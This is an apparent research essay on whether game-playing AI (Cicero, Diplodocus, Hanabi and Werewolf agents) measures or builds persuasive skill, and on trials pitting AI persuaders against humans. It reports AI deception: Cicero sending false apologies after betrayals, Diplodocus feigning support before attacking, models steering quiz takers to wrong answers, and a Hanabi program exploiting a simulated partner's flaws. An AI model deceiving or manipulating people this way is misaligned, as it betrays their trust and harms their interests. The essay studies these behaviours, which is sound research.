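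Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to how support works. An order to support an attack is useless unless it exactly matches the attack, so two allies who want to attack the same neighbour can still fail if one expects to strike in the north and the other in the south. When the researchers started training from human play instead of from scratch, the resulting program scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

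Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after learning only from self-play, so the number of players isn't the whole explanation. Being zero-sum doesn't explain the difference either, because seven-player Diplomacy also divides a fixed number of points among its players. But two Diplomacy players can gain together at the expense of a third, while six-player poker gives players far less reason to cooperate.

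Even in the two-player game, DORA had weaknesses, as the Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 programs did. A program trained only to beat DORA won about 86% of its games against DORA's strongest version.

### Staying close to human play

One remedy is to let the program look for good moves but charge it for straying from what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, called their version piKL. They first train a network to imitate human games, which gives a probability τ(a) that a person would choose action a. The program then looks for its own probabilities, π(a), that maximise

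expected score − λ · Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The sum measures how far the program's choices are from the human ones, and it is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the price of straying. If Q(a) is the score that the program expects from action a, the best choice is

π(a) proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

As an invented example, suppose that in some position people attack Munich 80% of the time and Berlin 20%, and the program estimates that attacking Berlin is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the program attacks Berlin about 22% of the time, barely more often than people do. With λ at 0.1 it does so about 40% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 practically always. In the driving game, where both sides of the road are equally good, even a small λ can make a program that rates them equally favour the side that people use.

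With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders in Diplomacy about as accurately as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network. DORA's first choice matched the human order only 29.1% of the time. In chess, Jacob and colleagues found that adding search to an imitation network raised its accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated about 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but it favours premise 3. People plan, so a program that plans can predict them slightly better, provided it starts from how they play.

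In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used piKL throughout self-play, varying λ to represent players who stick more or less closely to habit. They tested the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Among the 43 entrants with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer, and it was measured against human opponents rather than programs standing in for them.

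### Hanabi with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to lay down cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints, which can only name a colour or a number.

Self-play programs get very high scores by turning these hints into a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". A stranger would think the hint was about blue cards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues found in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) that such codes don't carry over to partners the programs didn't train with.

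*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes an even simpler test, which applied counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard algorithm for poker, to a tiny version of Hanabi. Across 30 separate runs the algorithm learned different codes, and players from runs with different codes misunderstood each other. The algorithm makes a poker program safe against strangers, but Hanabi is cooperative, and there it produced players that couldn't work with strangers who had learned a different code.

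Programs can do much better with strangers if they learn from people. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a piKL-based program using about 240,000 human games. Each of 56 recruits of mixed ability then played with the program and with a human expert, without knowing which was which. The teams averaged 17.18 points with the program and 14.54 with the experts, a modest lead given standard errors of 1.28 and 1.47. Expert recruits scored higher with human partners (23.14 points) than with the program (19.29), probably because serious players share well-known conventions.

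This result is encouraging for anyone who expects AI to become good with people, though it took a great deal of human data. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still called coordination with humans a significant open problem. They released only 3,079 human games to encourage methods that need less human data.

### Cheap talk

None of these players could speak freely. Economists call ordinary conversation cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines this as messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and can't be verified. An example is a poker player saying "I've got the king."

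In a two-player zero-sum game, neither player can gain from cheap talk unless the other makes a mistake. If a round of talk is added to a game with value v, the first player can still secure an average of v by talking nonsense and playing an equilibrium strategy, and the second can still hold the first to that average by ignoring the talk and playing an equilibrium strategy too. Poker players do sometimes talk an opponent into a bad fold, but that opponent would have done better not to listen. A program that learns poker by self-play has nothing to gain from learning to talk, so its success at poker isn't evidence that it would be good at talking.

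Talk becomes useful when interests overlap. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, a job applicant knows her own ability and the employer doesn't. If she would be happy only in a job that matches her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If a demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing.

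Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens between these extremes. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The employer wants to match the job's difficulty and pay to Sally's true ability, t. Sally wants them a little higher, at t + b, and she and the employer both know b. Each of them loses more the further the job is from their ideal. An exact claim is useless because Sally would always exaggerate a bit and the employer would always discount her claim to make up for it.

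A vague claim can still work. Suppose Sally says "low" if her ability is below some cut-off c and "high" otherwise. An employer who hears "low" will set the job at the middle of that range, c/2, and one who hears "high" will set it at (1 + c)/2. If Sally's ability is exactly c, she must like the two jobs equally, or she would lie. Her ideal, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

c + b = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

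c = ½ − 2b

With no conflict, b is 0 and the cut-off is ½. When b is 1/8, the cut-off falls to ¼, so "high" covers three quarters of all applicants and reveals little. Once b reaches ¼, the cut-off is 0 and talk conveys nothing. When b is small enough, Sally can use more than two messages and be more precise. The general theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair its proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

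Sally's intelligence is not part of this calculation. A brilliant applicant can convey no more than a dull one, because the limit comes from the conflict of interest, whose size the employer knows. This is a serious objection to the idea that persuasion must reward ever greater skill as chess does. But a real listener has to guess b, the size of the conflict. A clever persuader can influence that guess, and a con artist's main task is to seem to want what the victim wants. The model also leaves out evidence that a listener can check. In Bayesian persuasion, a speaker commits in advance to what evidence to reveal, and can do better than cheap talk allows.

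Real listeners are also more trusting than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), pairs of volunteers played a similar game for money. The sender saw a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose an action. As the conflict of interest grew, messages became less informative, as predicted. But in the version with the largest conflict, where the theory predicts that messages carry no information, senders told the truth more than predicted and receivers relied on the messages more than predicted. Playing up to 31 rounds didn't clearly change this.

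Cai and Wang found that senders earned, on average, about what the theory predicted, even though receivers trusted them more than it predicted. But these senders were ordinary volunteers who could send only numbers. A practised manipulator with a whole language to use might have profited from that extra trust.

### What a conversation lacks

Overlapping interests are only part of the difference. The training methods for chess and poker also relied on features that a conversation doesn't have:

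- The rules of a game fix the moves. A fundraiser can say anything, and the widow can change the subject, hang up or ring her son for advice.
- In chess the payoff is known, because a win is worth the same to everybody. Only the widow knows what would make the call worthwhile for her, and the charity may not know whether it wants £20 tonight or a donor who is still giving in five years.
- A computer can score a finished game at once and without error. A political canvasser may have to wait until election day, and even then can't tell which votes she changed.
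- A program that plays itself has a perfect simulator of its opponent, so it can replay any hand. Nobody can rerun a phone call to the same widow with a different opening line.

The lack of fixed moves is probably the easiest of these to overcome. A turn in Diplomacy often allows more than 10^20 combinations of orders, so DORA trained a network to propose a few promising ones. A language model likewise builds its sentences one piece at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Payoffs and results are sometimes available too. For example, a charity can record a donation as soon as a fundraising call ends.

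A simulator is much harder to replace. If AlphaZero's 44 million training games were ten-minute conversations with people, held one after another, they would take more than 800 years. A company with enough users could hold them at the same time, but it would still see only how each person replied to the message they received, not how they would have replied to a different message.

### A different route, through human text

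These differences rule out copying AlphaZero's method, though not superhuman persuasion itself. Language is a convention. Farrell and Rabin point out that it would be an equally good equilibrium for Sally to say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, if the employer understood the code. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) note that a program trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not arrive at English.

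Because large language models learn from human text, they start with English and much of what people accept as a reason. This gives them a conversational counterpart to τ, piKL's model of what a human would do in Diplomacy. Developers can then train them on measured human responses, rewarding messages that change people's minds. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, much like the one in piKL. Researchers have also combined the two lines of work in Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy while exchanging messages with other players.

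This answers the objection from the driving game, because a language model already knows which side of the road people use, but it doesn't supply the missing simulator. One could train a model against simulated listeners, but the Hanabi experiments show how that can go wrong. In 2022, Hu and colleagues trained a second program purely to get the best score with an imitation of human players. It averaged 23.19 points with the imitation, but 16.73 with the 56 recruits and 21.21 with a separate group of experts. The imitation was a mediocre partner, so Hu and colleagues suspected that the program had scored so well with it by learning to exploit its flaws. A language model that practises on simulated voters could likewise learn arguments that work only on the simulation. Training on real people's responses avoids that problem, but it needs a lot of people.

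## What games played by talking measure

Chess and poker programs win without using language, and DORA and Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy that bans messages. In some other games, talking is a large part of the play. A high score in one of those games looks like better evidence of persuasive skill, as long as the score came from the talking.

### How Cicero played Diplomacy

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately in pairs and don't have to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta built Cicero, an AI, to play this version. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how they joined a planner to a language model.

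The language model had 2.7 billion adjustable weights, which is small by 2026 standards. The researchers trained it on internet text and then on 40,408 online games containing about 12.9 million messages between players. A model that only imitates those messages talks like an ordinary player with no particular aim. So the researchers gave Cicero's model an extra input, an "intent", which lists the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it will ask the recipient to give.

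Cicero goes through these steps to write a message:

1. The planner predicts what every other player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far. It uses piKL, the method that weighs good moves against human habits.
2. It chooses the orders that do best against those predictions.
3. It lists the orders that the recipient is likely to agree to, and picks the ones that help Cicero most.
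4. The language model turns this plan into words. If Cicero is playing Italy and needs Austria's help to enter Bulgaria, it might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"
5. Filters throw out drafts that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

Cicero's planner trained by self-play without any talking, because simulating whole conversations would have taken too much computation. Cicero therefore developed much of its skill at choosing moves by playing against itself, but it learned to talk entirely from people.

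Step 3 is the closest Cicero comes to planning how to persuade someone. This planning is modest because Cicero asks only for things the recipient might well do anyway. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero related its messages only to the current turn's orders and did not model how they might affect a relationship later in the game. A good human player may spend several turns winning an ally's trust before asking for anything.

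Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes for each round of talks. Nobody told its 82 opponents that they were playing a program, and none of them wrote during a game that they suspected it. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. That is a very good result, but one player did better, so Cicero's play was "human-level", as described in the paper's title, rather than superhuman.

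### How often Cicero changed a player's plans

Cicero's score of 25.8% could reflect skill at negotiating or simply at moving its armies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the two. Each of its 24 games had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players came from Diplomacy forums, earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and knew beforehand that they would face a program.

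To tell whether a message persuaded someone, you need to know what that person would have done without it. The researchers therefore asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and copied Cicero's plans from its planner. Suppose England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden. The message counts as persuasive if the move to Sweden

- was not in Germany's planned orders, and
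- is in Germany's final orders.

The researchers scored one kind of deception, broken commitments, in a similar way. For example, Germany breaks a commitment if it promises to move to Sweden but leaves the move out of its final orders. People also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

The players and programs exchanged 27,665 messages, so the researchers trained a program to find the moves mentioned in them. Annotators made the training examples by rewriting 8,878 remarks from earlier human games in a formal notation that records who will do what and where. About half the remarks, such as "Lemme think about your idea", mentioned no move. In a check against a sample of about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases of persuasion that the program reported were real, and it found 72% of the real ones. But about half the broken commitments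 it reported were wrong.

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. They succeeded this often:

| | Persuading a person | Persuading Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by people | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Attempts by Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's plans. Distrust of machines may explain part of the gap. By the end of a game, players were good at spotting which opponents were Cicero, and they marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to each other. People also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with about 2% of their messages to one another (45 of roughly 2,280). Cicero may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league,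 where nobody knew that a program was playing.

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. That overstates its advantage a little, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, and if every seat had been equally likely to win, a Cicero would have won about 14 games. But Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did in all seven countries. People who played Austria finished with an average of 1.0, and Cicero with 7.9. In Turkey the averages were 1.1 and 6.9. The gap was smallest in Italy, at 3.9 and 4.1. Since Cicero persuaded half as well as its opponents and still beat them, it must have been winning some other way, so its victories can't be a measure of persuasion.

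### Taking the messages away

In a separate experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven countries, but only three of the copies could send messages. In a third of the games those three wrote ordinary English, in another third they could send only messages about moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games, which looked like conversation but had no relevant content.

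None of the message settings tested in Diplomacy made a significant difference to the score. The best setting, messages about moves only, scored 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, with a 95% range from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article for the University of Southern California, Lee (2024) writes that the results suggest negotiation plays little part in Cicero's talent. This comes close to the easy conclusion that Cicero doesn't need to talk. She also quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, calling Cicero's messages over a game "garbage".

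But every player receiving messages in those 180 games was a copy of Cicero, which is hard to persuade. Even people succeeded only 8.6% of the time. The range also leaves room for a real benefit, since 0.9 centres is nearly a fifth of the average country's total of just under five. The experiment didn't restrict Cicero's messages in games against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues list that as a future experiment, and Cicero might do worse in it, because people may attack a neighbour who won't answer them.

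Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped to build Cicero, also remembers its messages as more useful than these scores suggest. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour. He recalls that when Cicero was about to do something a player would dislike, its filters often rejected every honest draft, so it sent that player nothing. In the next round it quite often began with an apology such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra presumes it picked this up from human players, who make similar excuses after a silence. The excuse was false, but it worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it twice on the same player. The other player often took the move for an honest mistake and kept cooperating.

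A score based on moves misses this, because the apology doesn't propose a move. It also misses an agreement to form an alliance if nobody mentions a particular order. Cicero's words probably helped it more than the 10.9% suggests, though Zijlstra doesn't say how often the trick worked.

Zijlstra also describes a game without messages, which is relevant to the experiment with silent players. He played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which usually means war, but then kept ordering its units to support his when they didn't need it. He took this as an offer to work together and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. So a game without messages can still involve deception, as poker does.

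Cicero's language model is now very old, so its trouble with persuasion in 2024 is weak evidence of how well Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 could persuade in the same game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any large language model play the full game, so researchers could repeat the measurement with a current model.

### Werewolf and other games of hidden roles

In a social deduction game, players with secret roles argue over who is lying. The best known is Werewolf, also called Mafia. The version in *Werewolf Arena* (2024) has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. Each night the werewolves pick someone to kill, the doctor tries to protect someone, and the seer learns one player's role. Each day the survivors debate and vote one player out. The villagers win if they get rid of both werewolves, and the werewolves win if they last until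 the villagers no longer outnumber them.

Avalon replaces the killing with missions, which hidden traitors try to join and sabotage. Among Us is a video game in which the crew of a spaceship do tasks while one or more impostors kill them. Researchers have built tests for language models from all of these games.

Werewolf seems to need persuasion far more than Diplomacy does, because it has no armies and a werewolf who can't talk its way out of suspicion soon loses. But the other players are usually models. *Werewolf Arena* counts this as an advantage, since nobody has to pay people to judge the games. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out, however, that the resulting ratings only rank models against each other and can't be compared with human ability.

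The most prominent of these contests is on Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform run with Google DeepMind where models play one another. It started with chess in 2025 and added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, held the top two places at Werewolf. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says they could spot when a player's public claims didn't fit that player's votes, and could use this to build agreement among their teammates. A win rate therefore mixes lie detection with persuasion, and the teammates being persuaded here were models. A villager who reasons well and has sensible teammates can win without changing anybody's mind.

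*Beyond Survival* (2025) notes that researchers commonly score these games by results, such as how often a player wins or how long it survives. It instead grades speeches and votes separately, using games between skilled people as the standard. *WOLF* (2025) asks listeners what kind of deception, if any, each statement contains. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) comes closest to measuring persuasion. It records what observers believe about both the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation, so it can show that a speech changed a belief even if the speaker later lost.

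In that last study, though, every observer whose beliefs were measured was a model. A speech that changes a model's beliefs may not change a person's, just as the Hanabi program did well with an imitation of human players but worse with actual people. Findings about people may not apply to models either. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses speeches by language models in Chinese Werewolf games, draws on research into the signs that people are lying, but warns that this research doesn't validate the same signs as measures of deception by a model.

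*The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) is a rare study with human listeners. It describes an add-on trained to reword a language model's statements in Werewolf to shift the next speaker's likely response. Sixteen volunteers each played five games as the only person alongside six AI players. The people won 40% of their games. The trained agent had the highest win rate of all, and the volunteers voted against it less often than against the other AI players.

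Training an agent on how its speech affects other players can make people less suspicious of it. This result doesn't show that the agent is superhuman, since six of the 16 volunteers had never played Werewolf, and the only human in such a game depends heavily on AI teammates to succeed. A rerun with experienced players who know each other's habits would be a much harder test.

### What a test of persuasion needs

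Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An arithmetic exam written in French has poor construct validity for English children because it mostly measures their French. Five questions help to judge whether a game measures persuasion, and the fundraiser's call to the widow illustrates them. She wouldn't donate unless he spoke to her. She is a person, and she can hang up. The beliefs she forms about the charity may last for years, and acting on them costs her £20.

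| | Chess | Poker | Diplomacy | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the score fall if the player couldn't talk? | No, since the moves decide the game | No, since the programs win without talking | Not measurably when Cicero plays its own copies; untested against people | Probably, since players have little else to go on |
| Are the targets human? | Yes, when programs play people | Yes, in the matches against professionals | Yes, in Cicero's league; two to four per game in the later study | Rarely; most tests use only models |
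| Can they walk away? | Only by resigning | They can fold a hand, often cheaply | They can ignore a message, but must stay to win | No, they have to listen and vote |
| Does the belief outlast the game? | No | No, it concerns one hand | Hardly, though a betrayed player may stay wary | No, it concerns that game's roles |
| Does it cost them anything? | The game | Chips, and sometimes prize money | The game | The game, which costs a model nothing |

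Chess and poker fail on the first question, so the other answers hardly matter. Wins in Diplomacy don't measure persuasion, but the share of a player's suggestions that changed another player's plans does, and Wongkamjan and colleagues calculated it from the same games. Talking matters a great deal in Werewolf, but the listeners are usually AI models rather than people.

The third question probably matters more than it seems to. A player who has agreed to a game of Werewolf will hear every speech, but most people who receive a message from a stranger don't read to the end. Holding their attention is a large part of persuading them, and no game in the table tests it. Players also expect lies, which could make them harder to fool than the widow, who expects honesty from a charity. But they could be easier to fool, because they know the village is made up and being wrong hardly matters. We can't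 tell from a high score whether players are harder or easier to fool than she is.

### Whether the skills go together

If persuasion takes the same abilities as chess, according to premise 3, then systems that are good at one should be good at the other. Stockfish is an obvious exception, since it plays chess better than any human but can't use language. Chat models are more interesting cases because they can play chess and hold a conversation.

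chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small independent project, estimates how well they play. Each model receives the position as text and answers with a move. The project sets its scale by including programs whose ratings on Lichess, a chess website, are already known. These were some of the ratings after models released in November 2026 had joined the list:

| Player | Released | Rating |
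|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 |
| A program that moves at random | – | 400 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | −53 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o rank below random play because the random program always makes legal moves, while a model that makes an illegal move gets one retry and forfeits the game if that is illegal too. Many of the ratings are imprecise. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games, and its 95% range runs from 2038 to 2449. chessbenchllm predicts that the models would do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting their weaknesses.

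Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI could out-persuade human experts. Of the chat models on the chess list that were out by then, the strongest was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 2178. The project converts this to about 2040 on the scale that gives Carlsen 2804. The gap is 764 points, so the Elo formula gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(764/400)) ≈ 0.012

The chat model that plays chess best could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against Carlsen, roughly what Carlsen could expect against Stockfish. A system can therefore out-persuade experts and still be hopeless against the best chess players. Strong chess doesn't require persuasive skill either, since Stockfish can beat every human player but can't persuade anyone.

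Skill at chess and skill at persuasion could still tend to improve together. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and the Werewolf rankings on Kaggle in February 2026, as Kelly reported, and recent chat models are mostly better at chess than those of 2024. The simplest explanation is that more capable models get better at many things. That is a reason to expect more capable models to be more persuasive, but chess results add little to it because they are a poor guide to general capability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, still outranks every version of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, by more than a thousand points at chess.

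One system can also have both skills without connecting them. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a small language model that plays chess and explains its moves. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes how a network from the chess program Leela processes the position and the language model turns the result into a move and the reasons for it. The researchers rated Queen at 2697. Without the Leela network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Cicero has much the same design, with a strong game-playing component and a language model that writes the messages. Making the game-playing component stronger would make the messages more convincing only by giving the language model better plans to talk about.

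Less is known about how chat models compare with people at poker. In Kaggle's February 2026 contest, the top eight models played a tournament of two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, the game in which Libratus beat professionals. But the models played only each other, so the winner may still be a weak player. OpenAI's o3 won Kaggle's first chess exhibition, according to Chessdom, yet it rates 1334 on the chessbenchllm list, well below the 1628 of Maia-1100, a program trained to play like a human amateur. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models, and none beat Maia-1100. Several newer models now rate above Maia-1100, so chat models are catching up with ordinary players at chess, and their poker may be improving too.

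### Does practice at games transfer?

Even if the skills are separate now, training a chat model on games might improve its persuasion. Some evidence suggests that game training carries over to other tasks. In SPIRAL, a 2025 project, researchers trained language models by self-play on simple zero-sum games, including Kuhn's three-card poker, and the models then did better on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. That isn't so surprising, because a model that plays Kuhn's game well has to go through cases and compare averages, as in the calculation of the bluffing rate. The same habits help on a mathematics test, but they may not help a model persuade the widow.

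*The Stackelberg Speaker* comes closest to a test of transfer to people. The agent trained on how its words affected a model's responses and then did well with human players, but they were still playing Werewolf. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trained a model on games and then measured whether it got better at changing people's minds about something outside a game.

Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could train one copy of a chat model on Werewolf and another, for just as long, on something unrelated, such as programming. The original model and both copies would then each talk to a few thousand randomly assigned people about a charity, while a control group talked to a model about something else. If people gave more after talking to the Werewolf copy than after talking to either of the other two, training on the game would have made it more persuasive.

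Practising Werewolf could make a model better or worse at persuading people outside the game. The model gets a lot of experience in anticipating and answering suspicion, which ought to help with a doubtful donor. But the other players expect to hear lies and can't leave, so the model might also learn to press its case in a way that would make the donor hang up.

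## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

Winning at Werewolf or Diplomacy takes other skills besides persuasion. Researchers can compare AI with people more directly by giving both the same persuasive task, randomly assigning human listeners to one or the other, and measuring how much each persuades them. The speaker in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls randomised trials "the gold standard" for this purpose.

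### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. A listener reads a statement, such as "The voting age should be 16", and rates their agreement from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigns the listener at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control group.
3. The persuader argues for the statement while the two of them type messages to each other for several minutes. Listeners in the control group chat about something unrelated.
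4. The listener rates the statement again.
5. The researchers compare the groups' average ratings.

Suppose every group starts at an average of 50. Afterwards the control group averages 51, the listeners who talked to a person average 59, and those who talked to an AI average 64. (These figures are invented.) Then

effect of the human persuaders = 59 − 51 = 8

effect of the AI = 64 − 51 = 13

AI's lead = 13 − 8 = 5

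People may shift a little just from answering the same question twice, and the control group is used to measure that shift. The shift doesn't affect the AI's lead over human persuaders, which is 64 − 59 = 5 wherever the control group finishes. But it greatly affects claims that AI is so many times as persuasive as people. If the control group had finished at 55, the effects would have been 4 for people and 9 for the AI, and the AI would have looked more than twice as persuasive with the same lead.

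The average would rise by five points if every listener moved five points, or if one listener in twenty went from 0 to 100 and the rest stayed put. A five-point lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that five more people in every hundred changed sides.

Human persuaders cause a statistical problem that AI mostly doesn't. If one debater holds twenty conversations, those aren't twenty independent tests of debaters, because an unusually good debater will lift all twenty. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments are the largest comparison of AI with human experts, dealt with this by fitting a formula of roughly this kind:

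final rating = a × first rating + issue + group + persuader + listener + chance

The "group" term estimates the effect of talking to an AI, a debater or a canvasser, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. The "persuader" term accounts for differences in skill between individuals, so that the margin of error isn't too small.

Researchers also have to decide whether to tell listeners that they are talking to an AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. The model argued against whatever the participant had said first, on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, whereas the Diplomacy players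 had resisted Cicero, marking many of its messages as lies. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought its position was fixed in advance, so participants may have seen little point in arguing. An experiment that hides the partner's identity could therefore understate how persuasive an openly artificial partner would be, at least on topics as harmless as exercise.

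### Choosing the human opponents

Chess ratings made it clear in 1997 that beating Kasparov meant beating the best human player, but there is no such ranking of persuaders. If an AI out-persuades people picked at random from a survey website, that shows only that it is better than average, not that it is superhuman.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) describes four rough levels of persuasive ability: the median person, the median professional doing their own job, the human peak (such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person), and "genuinely superhuman" persuasion. Linch accepts that AI has beaten professionals in experiments, but still places it between the first two levels, because AI persuasion seems to have had much less effect in the real world than professional skill would suggest. Linch gives that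 impression more weight than the limited experimental evidence. Linch also counts building relationships and persuading people en masse as persuasion, so an AI could be superhuman at a typed ten-minute argument but mediocre in this broader sense.

Experiments can also test different skills. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk says AI systems are superhuman at getting secret information out of people. The claim follows experiments in which 16,000 people played social deduction games and had a reason to keep quiet if their partner was an AI. That skill would help a scammer a great deal, but an AI could have it without being able to change anyone's opinion about the voting age.

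Researchers who want strong human opponents can hold a contest and keep the winners, recruit people with titles, such as debating champions, or hire people who persuade for a living. Contest winners have shown only that they can beat the other entrants at the task. Debating champions have practised on judges, who are supposed to have an open mind, and professional fundraisers may be used to talking rather than typing. If persuaders are paid the same whether or not they succeed, a poor result may only mean that they didn't try very hard.

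### Results up to 2025

In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested written arguments without any conversation in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Participants rated their agreement with one of 56 claims about emerging policy issues from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words by a person or a Claude model, and rated their agreement again. Three people wrote arguments for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was small enough to be due to chance. Each new generation of Claude was also more persuasive than the one before.

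Neither side was at its best. The human writers weren't experts, as Anthropic acknowledged, and Claude's score was an average over four instructions. Claude would probably have scored higher if Anthropic had counted only the most effective instruction, which allowed the model to make up facts and sources.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues then had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4 online. In some debates, the opponent also received personal information about the participant, as EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion* explains. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time when it had that information. This fits Hinton's claim that AI gains from knowing about its target. A chess player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent would score about as well, so GPT-4's advantage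 was real but much smaller than the roughly 800 points between Stockfish and Carlsen.

Salvi's human debaters had no financial stake in the result. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 people who earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. That answer was wrong for about half the questions.

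Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% range 4.7 to 10.6). Some would have chosen that answer anyway, so people who worked alone serve as a baseline, and they got 70.2% right. When the persuader argued for correct answers, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and human persuaders raised it by 7.8. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, which could lose quiz takers money, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, almost twice the 7.8-point drop with the paid human persuaders.

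Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It started about 13 points ahead on the first question and lost roughly a point with each further one, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer when Claude argued for a wrong one followed its advice less afterwards, but there was little such change among those who had resisted a human persuader in the same way. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, had no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders, though it was better than they were at misleading people.

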